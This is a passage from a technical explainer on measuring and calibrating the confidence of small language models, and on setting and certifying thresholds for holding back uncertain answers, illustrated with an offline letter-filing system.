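| Health, combined | – | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Agreement between two answers can take only two values, so it leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break. Nguyen found that averaging signals gave worse results, but one of those signals was much weaker than the other. The combination is therefore a poor choice for a model that states 100 as its confidence after every answer.

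Even the second chain of reasoning may be unnecessary. The method in *TrAC* (2026) writes one full chain and measures the consistency of the answers that follow from it. This ranked answers better than agreement among eight full chains did, and took nearly the same time as a single generation.

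## Can training or hidden states give a small model a better confidence signal?

Repeated sampling adds computation for every document, while two other methods do most of theirs before the owner leaves. One trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer is right. The other trains the model to state a confidence that matches how often it is right. In models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, both have produced AUROCs of about 0.7 where untrained stated confidence was often near chance, and the second method has sometimes done better on tasks like those used in training. Both need thousands of answers marked right or wrong.

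### How a probe works

A probe's input is a hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer outputs for a token. The program first picks a layer, then either picks one token or averages over the whole answer. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. For example, if the hidden state has only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 1.0 and 0.8 and a constant of 0.1, the total is 0.9 and the probe outputs 0.71.

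The probe's weights come from labelled examples. The owner could run the model on 2,000 letters that a person has already filed, save a hidden state for each, and label the model's answer 1 if its folder matches the person's and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the probe's weights until its outputs are as close as possible to the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. The laptop already computes the hidden state when the model processes a new letter, so the probe adds almost no work.

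A probe can also learn a shortcut. If most errors in the training set involve contracts, a probe that only recognises contracts will do well on that set but miss a misfiled invoice. Tests on unfamiliar tasks help to show whether this has happened.

### Results on small models

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that a linear probe gave a weak confidence signal. The probe read the final layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Its AUROC was 0.55 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.53 across six unfamiliar tests. The average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no labels, did better, at 0.72 and 0.60.

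Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did better with a model of the same size in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*. They averaged the final layer's hidden states and fed them to a small neural network trained on answers to 16,000 maths problems. The network's AUROC averaged 0.72 over six tests, five of them from datasets it wasn't trained on, compared with 0.64 for average token probability and 0.50 for stated confidence. The two studies used different tasks and different probes, so it's unclear which of these explains the better result.

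Even a tiny part of the hidden layers can carry some signal. The *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, a replication project, describes a detector that uses 38 of the model's 348,160 neurons and correctly classified 76.5% of 780 separate test items. But good benchmark results may not carry over to real use. The documentation for Carnot-EBM's *per-token-ebm-gemma4-e2b-it-nothink*, a detector for Gemma 4 E2B, reports 75% accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions, but only four correct judgements on eight real questions. Eight questions are too few to measure accuracy, but the developers also explain why the detector fails. They say it responds to confidence instead of correctness, so it passes confident false answers and flags correct ones that hedge.

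### Reading doubt without labels

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) read uncertainty from hidden states without marking any answers right or wrong. They start with words that express doubt, such as "unclear" and "contradictory", and words that express certainty, such as "undisputed". An existing technique, the J-lens, estimates how changes in a middle layer affect the tokens a model writes later. This lets them work backwards from each word to a direction in the hidden states that makes the model more likely to write it.

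Subtracting the certainty directions from the doubt directions gives four axes: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. When the model finishes its written reasoning, the program measures how strongly the hidden state aligns with these axes. It multiplies that measurement by the average token entropy of the reasoning to get one score. If a letter has no due date, the separate axes might also show that the doubt comes from missing information.

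Across three models of 24 to 31 billion parameters and four tests, the score averaged an AUROC of 0.711. A direction learned from labelled data reached 0.688, and counting the tokens the model wrote reached 0.686. When Braun and colleagues compared answers of similar length, the AUROC for token count fell to 0.52, while their score stayed at about 0.69 and entropy alone reached 0.66. Hidden states added only a little information.

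Braun and colleagues also added the axes to the model's hidden states while it was running. This made the model hesitate even on simple questions, which is evidence that the axes affect its behaviour. However, they didn't test a small model, and a 4-billion-parameter model may not represent doubt as clearly.

### Stated and internal confidence on damaged images

If the colleague photographs the post instead of scanning it, some pictures will be dark or blurred. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two image-reading models of about 2 billion parameters on damaged pictures. Each model chose among four names for the food in 100 photographs, first clean and then with six kinds of damage at three strengths. Ferdous compared stated confidence with "internal" confidence, which here means average token probability, not the output of a probe.

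The table gives some of the AUROCs for Qwen2-VL-2B, with the approximate number of errors calculated from its accuracy.

| Image | Wrong answers out of 100 | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Slightly dark | 1 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Strong blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

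Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout. Token probabilities ranked its answers much better than stated confidence did on blurred, low-resolution and overexposed images, but Qwen made only a handful of errors in each of those conditions. Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions, but in at least three of them Qwen made only one mistake, so the AUROC depends only on where that one answer ranked. On very dark images, where errors were common, token probability had no advantage. The second model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a readable confidence, and its token probabilities ranked its answers less well than Qwen's did.

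A more serious failure is that on the very dark images, Qwen's accuracy fell from 99% to 22% while its average token probability fell by less than 6 percentage points. The prompt or the scoring may explain some of the drop in accuracy. In the follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous gave credit for correct replies that ignored the requested format, and the same model got 60% right on images darkened by the same amount. A 7-billion-parameter version, compressed to 4 bits, got 80% right, and the AUROC of its token probabilities was at least 0.89 in every condition.

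Reducing the smaller model from 16 to 4 bits lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but lowered its token-probability AUROC from 0.95 to 0.80. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs. The laptop could measure a photograph's brightness and prompt the colleague to retake it if necessary.

### A reward for honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a penalty called the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome:

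$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence.

Suppose the model files a certain kind of letter correctly 70% of the time. If it states 0.7, it earns 0.91 for each right answer and −0.49 for each wrong one, an average of 0.49. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 and −1, and the average drops to 0.40. For any true probability $p$, the expected reward is

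$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The penalty in the second term is zero only when $q=p$, so the model scores best by stating the true probability. The first term grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

Some other confidence penalties can reward bad answers. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that is right half the time and states a confidence of 0.5 would average a score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could score 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier penalty doesn't create this incentive.

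Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula differently. They assume a user who withholds every answer below some confidence threshold, then average the reward over all possible thresholds. A model trained this way should suit owners with different tolerances for error.

They had first tried putting the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose. This failed with Qwen3-4B, which declined about equally often at every threshold, and too often even when the prompt allowed any level of risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents RLEC, a newer method meant to make models follow such a threshold. *CalibraRL* (2026), which deals with answers drawn from retrieved documents, reports another difficulty with rewarding models for declining: they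 sometimes replied "I don't know" to questions that they got right on most other attempts.

Zhang and colleagues use a different reward in COREA, a system in which a small model passes doubtful questions to a larger one. During training, the small model answers each question eight times, and the penalty is the absolute gap between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. In theory, comparing the confidence with one answer at a time would reward overconfidence. A model that is right 70% of the time would have an average gap of 0.42 when it stated 0.7, but only 0.30 when it stated 1.0. In practice, the single-answer version did only a little worse, with an AUROC of 0.68 instead of 0.72.

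In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) do the repeated sampling during training rather than when the model is used. They draw several answers to each training question and measure how much their meanings vary. Using marked answers, they convert that variation into a probability of error, then train the model to state this probability after a single answer. The training changes only a small add-on, which the program can switch on after the answer is finished, so the answers stay the same.

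### Before and after training

The table compares each model's stated confidence before and after training. Wu and colleagues report a smoothed form of ECE, so their calibration figures aren't exactly comparable with the others.

| Method and model | Test | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B (Damani and colleagues) | HotpotQA, familiar | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.53 → 0.03 |
| | Six unfamiliar tests | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
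| Entropy-based, Qwen2.5-7B (Jenane and colleagues) | Trivia, familiar | 0.52 → 0.82 | 0.42 → 0.07 |
| | School maths, unfamiliar | 0.54 → 0.67 | 0.32 → 0.03 |
| COREA, Qwen2.5-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | One familiar and five unfamiliar tests | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.45 → 0.12 |
| Brier reward, Qwen3-4B (Wu and colleagues) | Competition maths, familiar | 0.72 → 0.90 | 0.63 → 0.18 |
| | Short factual questions, unfamiliar | 0.56 → 0.70 | 0.82 → 0.46 |

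On the unfamiliar tests that have their own row, AUROC ends up between 0.67 and 0.70. This is clearly better than untrained stated confidence, but close to the 0.67 that P(True) averaged without any training in Kapikiran and colleagues' three small models. They used different questions, and none of the four studies includes P(True) in its main comparison, so an owner should try P(True) before training.

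Part of the gain also comes from having the model reason about its uncertainty before giving a number. When Jenane and colleagues prompted the untrained model to do this, its AUROC on school maths rose from 0.54 to 0.62. Training added another 0.05. Damani and colleagues found that small classifiers judged answers better when they could read a written analysis of the uncertainty, while larger ones could infer the uncertainty from the solution alone.

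Calibration is less dependable on unfamiliar tasks. Jenane and colleagues also trained a model with a Brier reward. On school maths, an unfamiliar task, it ranked answers as well as their own method did, but its ECE was 0.33, slightly worse than before training. Their own method's ECE was much better, at 0.03, though that result comes from a single unfamiliar test.

Qwen3-4B got about 6% of Wu and colleagues' factual questions right both before and after training. The published figures imply that if the program withheld every answer with confidence below 0.5, at least 89% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. On competition maths, the trained model ranked its answers better than OpenAI's GPT-5 did (0.90 against 0.71), but it solved 40% of the problems, compared with 68% for GPT-5.

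A model can also learn to rate each step of a solution separately, even if the training data has labels only for final answers. Wu and colleagues set the confidence of the whole solution equal to that of its weakest step and then applied the Brier reward. The AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79. They tested only maths problems, but a similar method might show the owner which amount or date in a summary to check.

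In Zhang and colleagues' study, adding the confidence reward to ordinary reinforcement learning made the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, better calibrated but somewhat less accurate. Its ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.07, and its accuracy fell from 54.0% to 49.5%. The reward didn't reduce accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter model.

COREA's savings depend on its larger model, which has 32 billion parameters. On two sets of questions outside maths, the small model sent 59% of the questions to the larger one, and the system got 69.7% right. Sending the same share at random would give about 68.7%, so the confidence signal added only about one percentage point. On the three unfamiliar maths tests, it added about three points.

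The choice of training examples matters too. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes training Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how well its repeated answers agreed. The first version trained only on questions where the model's most common answer was right. The target confidences were then nearly all alike, and AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Training on all 2,000 questions raised it to 0.77 on separate trivia questions. This second version wasn't part of the original plan, so the result needs confirmation. It suggests that the training set for the laptop's model should include the letters the model misfiled.

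### Cactus Hybrid

In July 2026, the company Cactus released Cactus Hybrid, which adds a probe to Gemma 4 E2B, a model that anyone can download, and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The developer HenryNdubuaku explains in the launch post, *Cactus Hybrid*, that the probe has 68,000 parameters and reads one middle layer while the model writes. It weights the tokens differently, combines them and outputs the probability that the answer is wrong. The program returns 1 minus that probability as the confidence. The probe reads at most the first 1,024 tokens of an answer, so it can miss the end of a long one.

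The published results come from Cactus itself. Cactus reports that the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.814 on 12 tests kept out of the training data, compared with 0.549 for token entropy. Entropy did especially badly on speech and images, where it often scored below chance. On the five text tests, the probe averaged 0.81 and entropy 0.68, so the probe's advantage on text is about half its advantage across all 12 tests.

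The probe scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on four audio tests, although its training data contained no audio. This is good evidence that it doesn't rely on a shortcut tied to one kind of question. Cactus also tried simpler probes, including a linear one that averaged the hidden states. It reached 0.773, so most of the performance doesn't depend on the more elaborate design.

Compression is a problem for this probe too. On the difficult MMLU-Pro questions, the 4-bit model's accuracy fell to 28% and the probe's AUROC dropped towards 0.5, although Cactus advertises that the same probe works on 16-bit, 4-bit and 3-bit versions of the model. The 16-bit results may therefore overstate how well the probe works on a compressed copy.

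Cactus also says the model can match Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on most tests by sending 15 to 35% of questions to the cloud. Its documentation lists the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as the cloud model, while the launch post and product page list Flash-Lite. An offline laptop would have to hold those questions back instead.

There appears to be no independent test of the probe. At launch, Cactus hadn't published the study behind it or a comparison with repeated sampling. One reader asked for that comparison, and HenryNdubuaku replied that sampling drains the battery and works moderately well, mainly in models of 7 billion parameters or more. The company promised to share its results.

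### Labels before deployment

A probe or a trained model can produce a confidence on the laptop without an answer key, because the labels are used beforehand. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions with known answers, and Zhang and colleagues on 16,000. Jenane and colleagues took their training target from the spread of repeated answers, but they still needed right-or-wrong marks, which GPT-4o-mini supplied, to turn that spread into a probability. U-Space can score answers without labels, but its score isn't a probability, so the owner would still need marked answers to find the error rate at a given score.

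For filing, the owner may already have the labels, because a person chose the folders for the old letters and the program can compare the model's choices with those. Summaries take more work because somebody has to check each summary against its letter. The owner should also set aside some marked documents for testing, preferably from later months or new senders, since a random split would put near-identical bills from the same supplier in both sets.

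Fitting a probe is much easier to do at home than training the model itself. A laptop can fit a linear probe to a few thousand saved hidden states, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their models on eight data-centre graphics processors. But a probe works only with the model it was trained on, so after switching models, the owner would have to run the marked documents through the new one and train the probe again.

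## Below what confidence should the system hold an answer back?

The right threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a held-back answer. If misfiling a letter is ten times as bad as leaving it for the owner, the laptop should hold back every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. A small model's confidence rarely matches its actual chance of being right, so the owner has to correct the confidences using answers marked right or wrong, then test the threshold on other marked answers. Few small models have passed a strict test of this kind, and a threshold that works for one task can fail badly on another.

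### The cost rule

Suppose a letter left for the owner costs one minute and a misfiled letter costs ten. If the laptop's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, filing the letter costs $10(1-p)$ minutes on average. At $p = 0.95$ that is half a minute, so filing is cheaper. At $p = 0.8$ it is two minutes, so the laptop should leave the letter for the owner. In general, it should hold an answer back when

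$$p < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{hold}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

If withholding an answer has a loss of 1 and giving a wrong answer has a loss of 10, the system should withhold any answer with confidence below 0.9. This rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes its general form, which is to withhold an answer whenever the expected loss from giving it exceeds the loss from withholding it.

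Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for scoring exams, on a different scale. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 0, −1 and −10, which are the penalties in the filing example.

Different folders can have different thresholds. A bill filed under Advertising may go unread until the reminder arrives, while one filed under Banking will probably be found sooner. If the first mistake wastes 50 minutes and the second wastes 5, the thresholds are 98% and 80%.

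The rule works only if $p$ is a real probability. In the ten invented filings, the varied signal gave four documents a confidence of at least 0.90, and one of those four was wrong. Filing those four and holding back the other six would take 16 minutes, 10 for the error and 6 for the documents held back. Holding back all ten would take only 10. The signal was overconfident about those four, so the threshold let through answers that weren't worth the risk. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* states more generally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

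### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Telling the model to answer only if it is at least 90% sure may not make it hold back more answers, though it would be simpler. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this kind of instruction on twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using short factual questions. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the share of questions the models declined, but that share fell by 5.5 percentage points.

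The prompt's wording affected how often the models declined to answer much more than the confidence threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share of declined questions by less than one percentage point. The threshold hardly affected the decision even when the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was right.

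A program can instead compare the model's stated confidence with the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested both approaches on very hard questions with large penalties for errors. When Gemma-3n-E4B decided for itself whether to answer, it scored −0.86, on a scale where declining every question scores 0. Comparing its stated confidence with the threshold raised the score to −0.30, which is still worse than declining every question, because the stated confidence was far too high.

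Training a model to follow a threshold has had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of the questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, although a lower threshold should have led it to answer more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at a threshold of 75% from 1% to over 90%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. Newer methods such as RLEC may do better, but for now it is safer to have a program apply the threshold.

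### Correcting the confidence

The two most common corrections start by converting a confidence $c$ to its log-odds, called the logit. They rescale the logit and then convert it back:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$$\text{Temperature scaling: } \hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{Platt scaling: } \hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

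This $T$ is separate from the temperature that controls how the model writes text. The program sets $T$, or $a$ and $b$, so that the corrected confidences match a set of marked answers as closely as possible. The table shows how some invented settings change two confidences.

| Original confidence | Temperature, T = 2 | Temperature, T = 100 | Platt, a = 0.5 and b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
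| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Temperature scaling can lower a high confidence towards 0.5 but not below it, while Platt scaling can go below 0.5 because $b$ shifts every logit by the same amount. A stated confidence of 100% has an infinite logit, so the program must first reduce it slightly, for example to 99%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) measured how Platt scaling affects P(True), using Qwen3-14B, 2,000 trivia questions, and thresholds of 65% and 85%. With the original values, the program released 71% of the answers on average, and 36% of those were wrong. After Platt scaling on 500 other marked questions, it released 20%, and 23% of those were wrong. Only the scaled version scored better than holding back every answer.

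About 200 marked answers may be enough to fit the correction. With OLMo 3 7B and a threshold of 75%, Moon found that using the original P(True) values did far worse than holding back every answer. A correction fitted to 100 marked answers still did slightly worse than holding everything back, one fitted to 200 did slightly better, and one fitted to all 2,540 improved on that only a little.

### What recalibration can't change

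Shen tested how much such corrections help on an ordinary laptop, a MacBook Air with 32 gigabytes of memory. The eleven models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and ran in compressed form. Each answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Shen used 200 questions from each set for calibration and the remaining 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA for testing.

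In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right answer came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

Shen's first result proves what Grimbly's repaired confidences showed in practice: a correction that preserves the order of the confidences can't improve error detection. If $g$ is a strictly rising curve, then

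$$g(c) \geq \tau \quad\text{exactly when}\quad c \geq g^{-1}(\tau)$$

Any threshold applied after the correction therefore lets through the same answers as some other threshold would have before it.

Correcting the confidence values can lose information. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the marked answers, reduced the number of distinct confidence values in Shen's data from an average of 20 to about 5. Answers on the same step get the same confidence, so no threshold can separate them. Platt scaling kept all the values distinct.

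Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that temperature scaling can slightly change how letters rank by confidence if the program applies it to the scores of all the folders instead of to a single confidence. Suppose one letter has only two plausible folders, with scores of 1 and 0, and another has a leading folder at 3.3 and nine others at 0. The leading folders have probabilities of 73% and 75%. At a temperature of 2 these become 62% and 37%, so the second letter now ranks below the first. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but barely improved selective accuracy.

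To detect errors better, the system needs a signal that more often ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Terven and colleagues used 8,000 labelled examples to train an add-on to Qwen3-14B that judges answers. It raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85. With it, the program could release 31% of the answers instead of 20%, and 14.5% of the released answers were wrong instead of 23%. Using the same labels only to rescale the original P(True) hardly changed the results.

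Shen's second result concerns models that are always more than 50% confident but less than 50% accurate. Temperature scaling leaves every confidence above 0.5, so the average confidence must exceed the accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} > 0.5 - \text{accuracy}$$

For a model with 25% accuracy, no temperature can bring the ECE below 0.25. In eight of the 22 pairings of model and test, the best temperature was 100, the highest that Shen allowed. In five of those eight, the ECE ended up within one percentage point of the lowest value that any temperature can give, and in the other three it was within three points. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of ARC questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.69 at first, 0.26 after temperature scaling and 0.03 after Platt scaling. Its confidences after Platt scaling closely matched its accuracy but were useless for filing, because they were all about 25% and the system should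 hold back every answer with confidence that low.

### Turning marked answers into a guarantee

A low error rate on a few marked answers may be luck. The third part of Shen's study uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a statistical method from 1934, to allow for this. If $k$ of the $n$ answers above the threshold are wrong, the bound $U$ is the error rate at which a result this good would have only a small probability $\delta$:

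$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i} = \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the owner can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most $U$. *COIN* (2025) uses the same bound to set thresholds for question answering, and notes that the bound's actual confidence level is never below the stated one.

A model that is wrong 10% of the time has a probability of $0.9^{n}$ of getting $n$ answers in a row right. This probability is 5.2% for 28 answers and 4.7% for 29, so it takes 29 error-free answers to certify with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 10%.

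That assumes the owner chose the threshold before seeing the results. If the owner tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best, each one has its own chance of passing by luck. Dividing the allowed 5% chance by 20 corrects for this. Each threshold must then pass at $\delta = 0.0025$, which takes 57 error-free answers.

| Risk to certify | One fixed threshold, no errors | One fixed threshold, one error | Best of 20 thresholds, no errors | Best of 20 thresholds, one error |
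|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 27 | 38 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 57 | 79 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 117 | 161 |

These numbers count only answers above the threshold, so if the laptop holds back half the letters, the owner needs twice as many marked letters. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes how to avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one batch of marked answers and certifying it on a separate batch. The second batch then only has to be large enough to test one fixed threshold.

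A certificate limits the average error rate of the answers the laptop gives, while the cost rule applies to each answer. Suppose the laptop files fifty letters with a 99% chance of being right and ten with a 60% chance. The average error rate is 7.5%, which is below a 10% limit, but filing each of the ten doubtful letters loses four minutes on average, while holding it back loses only one. With these figures, a 10% certificate shows only that using the laptop loses no more time on average than leaving every letter for the owner. It also allows an average of up to four misfiled letters for every forty the laptop files.

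### Three passes out of 22

Shen applied this procedure to all 22 pairings, using 200 calibration questions and correcting for the choice of threshold. Only three qualified at a 20% risk, and none did at 10%. The table includes all three and some that failed.

| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC | Share answered under the 20% certificate | Error rate on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.66 | 99.8% | 8.1% |
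| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9% | 0.58 | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.63 | 43.6% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.51 | not certified | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 75.8% | 0.54 | not certified | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.58 | not certified | – |

On ARC, the two qualifying models passed mainly because they were accurate. Without a threshold, Qwen2.5-14B would have been wrong on 8.2% of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 12.1%, so holding answers back made little difference. The threshold helped Qwen2.5-14B much more on TruthfulQA, where it cut the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2% by holding back more than half the answers. Qwen2.5-7B was the only model with fewer than 10 billion parameters to qualify, and it did so only on ARC.

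No model passed at 10%, partly because the sample was small. With 20 thresholds to choose from, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most 8 errors and still pass. Qwen2.5-14B would make about 16 at its usual rate, even though its true risk on ARC is probably below 10%. By a standard approximation, an even chance of proving that would take about 2,200 marked answers, or about 750 with one fixed threshold.

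Chance also affects which models pass. Gemma 3 12B made fewer errors on the ARC test than Qwen2.5-7B but received no certificate. With 20 thresholds, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most 24 errors and still be certified at the 20% level. Gemma's usual error rate would give about 22, so an unlucky calibration set could easily put it over the limit.

Token probabilities give better results than stated confidence on the same kind of questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a 10% risk limit on ARC and used about 586 marked questions for calibration. Qwen3-4B answered 85% of the questions with a 7% error rate, compared with 12.6% when it answered all of them. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% with an error rate of about 7%, and Gemma 3 4B answered 29% with a 5% error rate.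 They used uncompressed models and a larger calibration set than Shen, so token probabilities alone may not explain the better results.

In Salem and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B's measured error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of repeated trials, although their method was meant to limit such failures to 5%. They attribute the excess to the size of the calibration set. Another likely cause is that their basic method chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried, and some apparent failures may reflect random variation in the test questions. On the much harder MMLU-Pro, these models could answer almost no questions under a 10% error limit.

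### Using a threshold on another task

Shen also took thresholds that kept the error rate within 20% on ARC and used them on TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit there, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The last two columns show the results when Shen applied temperature scaling separately to each task before transferring the threshold.

| Model | Share answered | Wrong answers | Share answered, recalibrated | Wrong answers, recalibrated |
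|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |

The models were less accurate on TruthfulQA than on ARC but stated similar confidences, so a threshold set on ARC let most of their wrong answers through. Recalibration brought Gemma 3 12B close to the limit. It couldn't help Llama 3.1 8B, because that model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

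Moving from an easier task to a harder one is riskier than the reverse. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and used it on the harder PopQA with a threshold of 75%, the system scored worse than if it had held back every answer. Terven and colleagues got the same result when they moved from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. At a threshold of 65%, at most 35% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 63% were.

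A threshold transferred in the other direction usually holds back good answers. Salem and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 29% of ARC questions with a threshold from MMLU-Pro, compared with 70% with one calibrated on ARC. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B answered none with thresholds from MMLU-Pro. For Llama, 25 marked ARC questions were too few to certify any threshold, since at least 29 are needed. It could answer 28% of the questions with 50 marked questions, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500.

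A new language can have the same effect as a harder task. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models' results in English and other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points and confidence by only 1.8, so thresholds set for 95% accuracy in English didn't carry over to the other languages. If the office starts receiving letters in Thai, the owner needs marked letters in Thai to set the threshold for them.

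A threshold can also fail when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason in steps, 20.3% of the answers that passed the old threshold were wrong, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Switching to more formal wording had little effect.

### Averages that hide a bad folder

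A threshold can also fail when the mix of familiar kinds of letters changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. Defining difficulty by the model's own confidence exaggerated the problem, but the failure rate was still 31% when another model judged difficulty. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty reduced the failure rate to 2% or less.

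Even without such a change, a good average can hide one bad category. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, studied compressed models of 7 to 72 billion parameters that accept or reject information extracted from medical records. They set a 5% limit on how often a compressed model could disagree with its uncompressed original. One 70-billion-parameter model met the limit overall but disagreed with the original on 17.4% of its rejections. They then set separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting, and sent all of that model's rejections to the original. They certified agreement with the original, not correctness, but a folder such as Tax could have the same problem.

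Guaranteeing each folder separately takes more labels. To certify ten folders at 10% risk, with 95% confidence that all ten certificates hold, the owner would need 51 error-free answers in each. The bound also assumes that the marked documents are independent, so 29 monthly bills from one electricity company don't count as 29 separate tests. Similarly, Lazem and Teahan used only one decision per patient for their strictest certificate.

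### Before leaving the model alone

For the filing job, the owner could follow the steps below, using letters that a person has already sorted. The numbers are for a case where an error is ten times as bad as holding a letter back.

1. Fix the model file, prompt, folder list and confidence signal. Changing any of them means testing again.
2. Collect about 350 recent letters of the kinds expected during the absence, with as few near-duplicates as possible, and check that each is in the right folder. Random mistakes in the labels mostly make the threshold stricter. When Salem and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 9%.
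3. Put 200 letters in a first batch and the rest in a second. Run the model on the first batch and fit Platt scaling to the results. If nearly all the confidences are the same, choose another signal.
4. Set the threshold at 0.9, or higher for folders where a mistake would be especially expensive, and don't change it after looking at the second batch.
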